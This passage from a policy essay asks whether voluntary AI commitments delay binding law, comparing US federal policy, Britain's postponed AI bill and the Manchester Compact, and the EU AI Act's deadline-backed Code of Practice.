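American federal policy fits neither account well. The White House obtained voluntary promises from leading companies in July 2023, and more than three years later the country still has no federal licensing law for AI models. Yet many politicians opposed such a law for other reasons, so the promises may have made no difference. When the government wanted a model withdrawn, it used export controls, which long predate those promises. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, saw the June order as the basis for a workable system that lacked only compulsion.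 The government used compulsion a week after that article, but without the published rules that would make it workable. Congress has since had several bills to consider, including one that would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems.

The critics' strongest recent example is Britain, where a parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September 2026. Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the bill has to wait for the Manchester Compact, any G20 member can delay British law by dragging out the negotiations. But British governments had been putting off a bill since 2024, before anyone had proposed the Compact, so the Compact may be a new justification for a delay that would have happened anyway.

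A voluntary code seems most likely to delay a law when no legal deadline backs the code. The EU avoided this by setting a deadline in the AI Act. If the Code of Practice had not been ready by August 2025, or the AI Office had found it inadequate, the Commission could have imposed common rules instead. Developers therefore had a reason to help finish the Code, and refusing to sign it would not have freed them from the underlying duties. Britain could do something similar by publishing its bill before the G20 negotiations end and setting a date for taking it to Parliament, whether or not the other members agree.
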